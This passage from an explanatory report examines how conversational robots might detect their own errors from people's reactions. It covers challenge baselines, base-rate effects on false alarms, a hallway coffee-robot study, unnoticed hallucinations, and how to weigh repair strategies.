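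The published figures imply that the baseline detected 34 of the 86 errors in the 20 test conversations. It also raised 163 false alarms, so only 34 of its 197 alarms (17%) were correct. For attempts to correct the device, 9 of its 106 alarms (8%) were correct. A robot that apologised at every error alarm would have apologised unnecessarily about eight times per conversation.

The cause is the same as with ELLA's safety filter, where harmful replies were rare. If a detector recognises a share *r* of the windows with errors and raises false alarms in a share *f* of the others, and errors occur in a share *p* of all windows, then

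$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector recognises 80% of the windows with errors and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The next table shows the expected results for 10,000 windows.

| Windows with errors | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced data) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 11.35% | 908 | 1,773 | 34% |
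| 3.33% | 266 | 1,933 | 12% |

A developer who tested this detector only on balanced data would expect four out of five alarms to be correct, but most would be false in real conversations. Cao and colleagues balanced their training data by generating artificial examples of errors, but tested the detector on conversations with the natural proportion of errors.

The 2026 edition used webcam videos of people watching clips of robots and humans. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline detector that predicted from a viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to clips with and without a failure, was 50.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Failures made up 87% of the data, so the detector labelled nearly every clip a failure. Three teams submitted detectors, and each beat the baseline in at least one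 contest. But the viewers were only watching, and someone a robot has just interrupted might react more visibly.

### Reactions to a coffee robot

People react to robots' errors in public. When Stiber and colleagues put their coffee robot in a university hallway, 49 people saw it make 43 errors, such as forgetting the coffee capsule, and reacted visibly to 42 of them. The language model was switched off, so people were reacting to mechanical errors rather than to anything the robot said in conversation.

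The difficulty is that people did many of the same things when nothing was wrong.

| Reaction | During errors (share of 43 errors) | At other times (share of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

Interactions lasted over five minutes on average, so people had far more time to smile during a whole interaction than during a single error. They may therefore have smiled more per minute during errors. Even so, a smile alone is weak evidence of an error. Grimaces and shocked looks are better evidence, but each accompanied fewer than a quarter of the errors. The most useful sign was people stepping in to help, for example by placing a cup under the machine, but people have no opportunity to do this with a robot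 that only talks.

People also reacted late, on average 19 seconds after the error first became visible. A conversational robot could speak several more times before then, although people would probably notice an interruption sooner than a missing capsule.

People's comments were more informative, at least in groups. Based on the published percentages, groups volunteered details about 22 of the 23 errors they saw, while people on their own did so for 3 of 20. One person thought the robot hadn't pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule. A language model could use such a comment to work out what had gone wrong, if it could separate the comment from the rest of the group's conversation.

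People's reactions show that they are surprised, but not necessarily that the robot has made an error. Some participants thought the robot was making a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly, though its developers had designed it to do so. Others reacted when it succeeded at a step it had previously failed, with remarks like "oh it worked this time".

### Errors that nobody notices

People can react to an interruption or a repeated answer without outside knowledge, because they know they hadn't finished speaking or have heard the answer before. They can react to a hallucination only if they know or suspect that the statement is false.

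Suppose a robot receptionist tells a visitor that the café closes at five, when it closes at four. The visitor smiles, thanks the robot and later finds the café locked, out of view of the robot's camera. If only one visitor in ten knows the right time, even a perfect detector of reactions would catch at most a tenth of these errors. Software that learned from reactions might count the false answer as a success, because the visitor looked pleased.

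The pupils in Hatfield who hadn't solved a question were in a similar position to this visitor. Some patients in Paris blamed their own hearing instead of correcting the robot.

The competition's labels have the same gap. A false bus time is a suitable reply to a question about buses, so someone marking the video would have no reason to count it as an error unless the user objected. A detector trained on these labels would therefore have few labelled examples of believable hallucinations to learn from.

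People's reactions are therefore most useful for errors that the robot's software could often detect without them. The software can find repetition by comparing replies. If the microphone is on, it can also find some interruptions by checking whether the person kept talking after the robot began. To find a hallucination, it has to check the reply against its sources or records.

### What to do after an alarm

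There is little direct evidence on which responses work once an LLM-driven robot detects a possible error. Stiber and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which people preferred a robot that detected errors itself to one that waited for someone to report them, but that work did not compare different ways of repairing errors.

The best evidence on admitting uncertainty is still the experiment on electric circuits, in which Swedish students followed the robot less often when it seemed unsure. However, the experiment tested this only when the robot's answers were correct.

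When a robot rephrases what it said, it may help someone who didn't hear or understand, but it won't correct a false answer. Asking the person to rephrase is riskier. The man in Stockholm who mentioned swimming reworded his answers and still got the same reply. In the Drexel experiment, asking people to repeat themselves was one of the deliberate errors, so such requests may not be harmless. A question that shows what the robot did understand, such as "By who?" from the Paris robot, lets the person know which part to repeat. Nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves more trust than a general request to repeat.

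Pepper apologised for each wrong answer in the Hatfield study, but the researchers had no comparison group in which it did not apologise. The Drexel researchers plan to test whether acknowledging an error or apologising for it restores trust, according to Humanoid Guide.

**Calling staff.** Staff can correct a false answer that the model would only repeat, as they did at a hospital in Paris, but this can burden them. Stiber and colleagues cite observations that workers with coffee robots in Japan often dealt with errors daily and had to work out the solutions themselves.

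The cost of a false alarm should affect the choice. If a repair brings a benefit *B* after a real error and has a cost *C* after a false alarm, it is worthwhile on average only when

$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{correct alarms}}$$

For the competition's baseline, the ratio on the right is 163/34, or about 4.8. Pausing for a second to let the person speak could easily meet this condition, because an unnecessary pause does little harm. Calling a nurse probably wouldn't, because the nurse would make almost five unnecessary trips for every useful one. The robot has a much better reason to call somebody when a person directly asks for help than when they frown.
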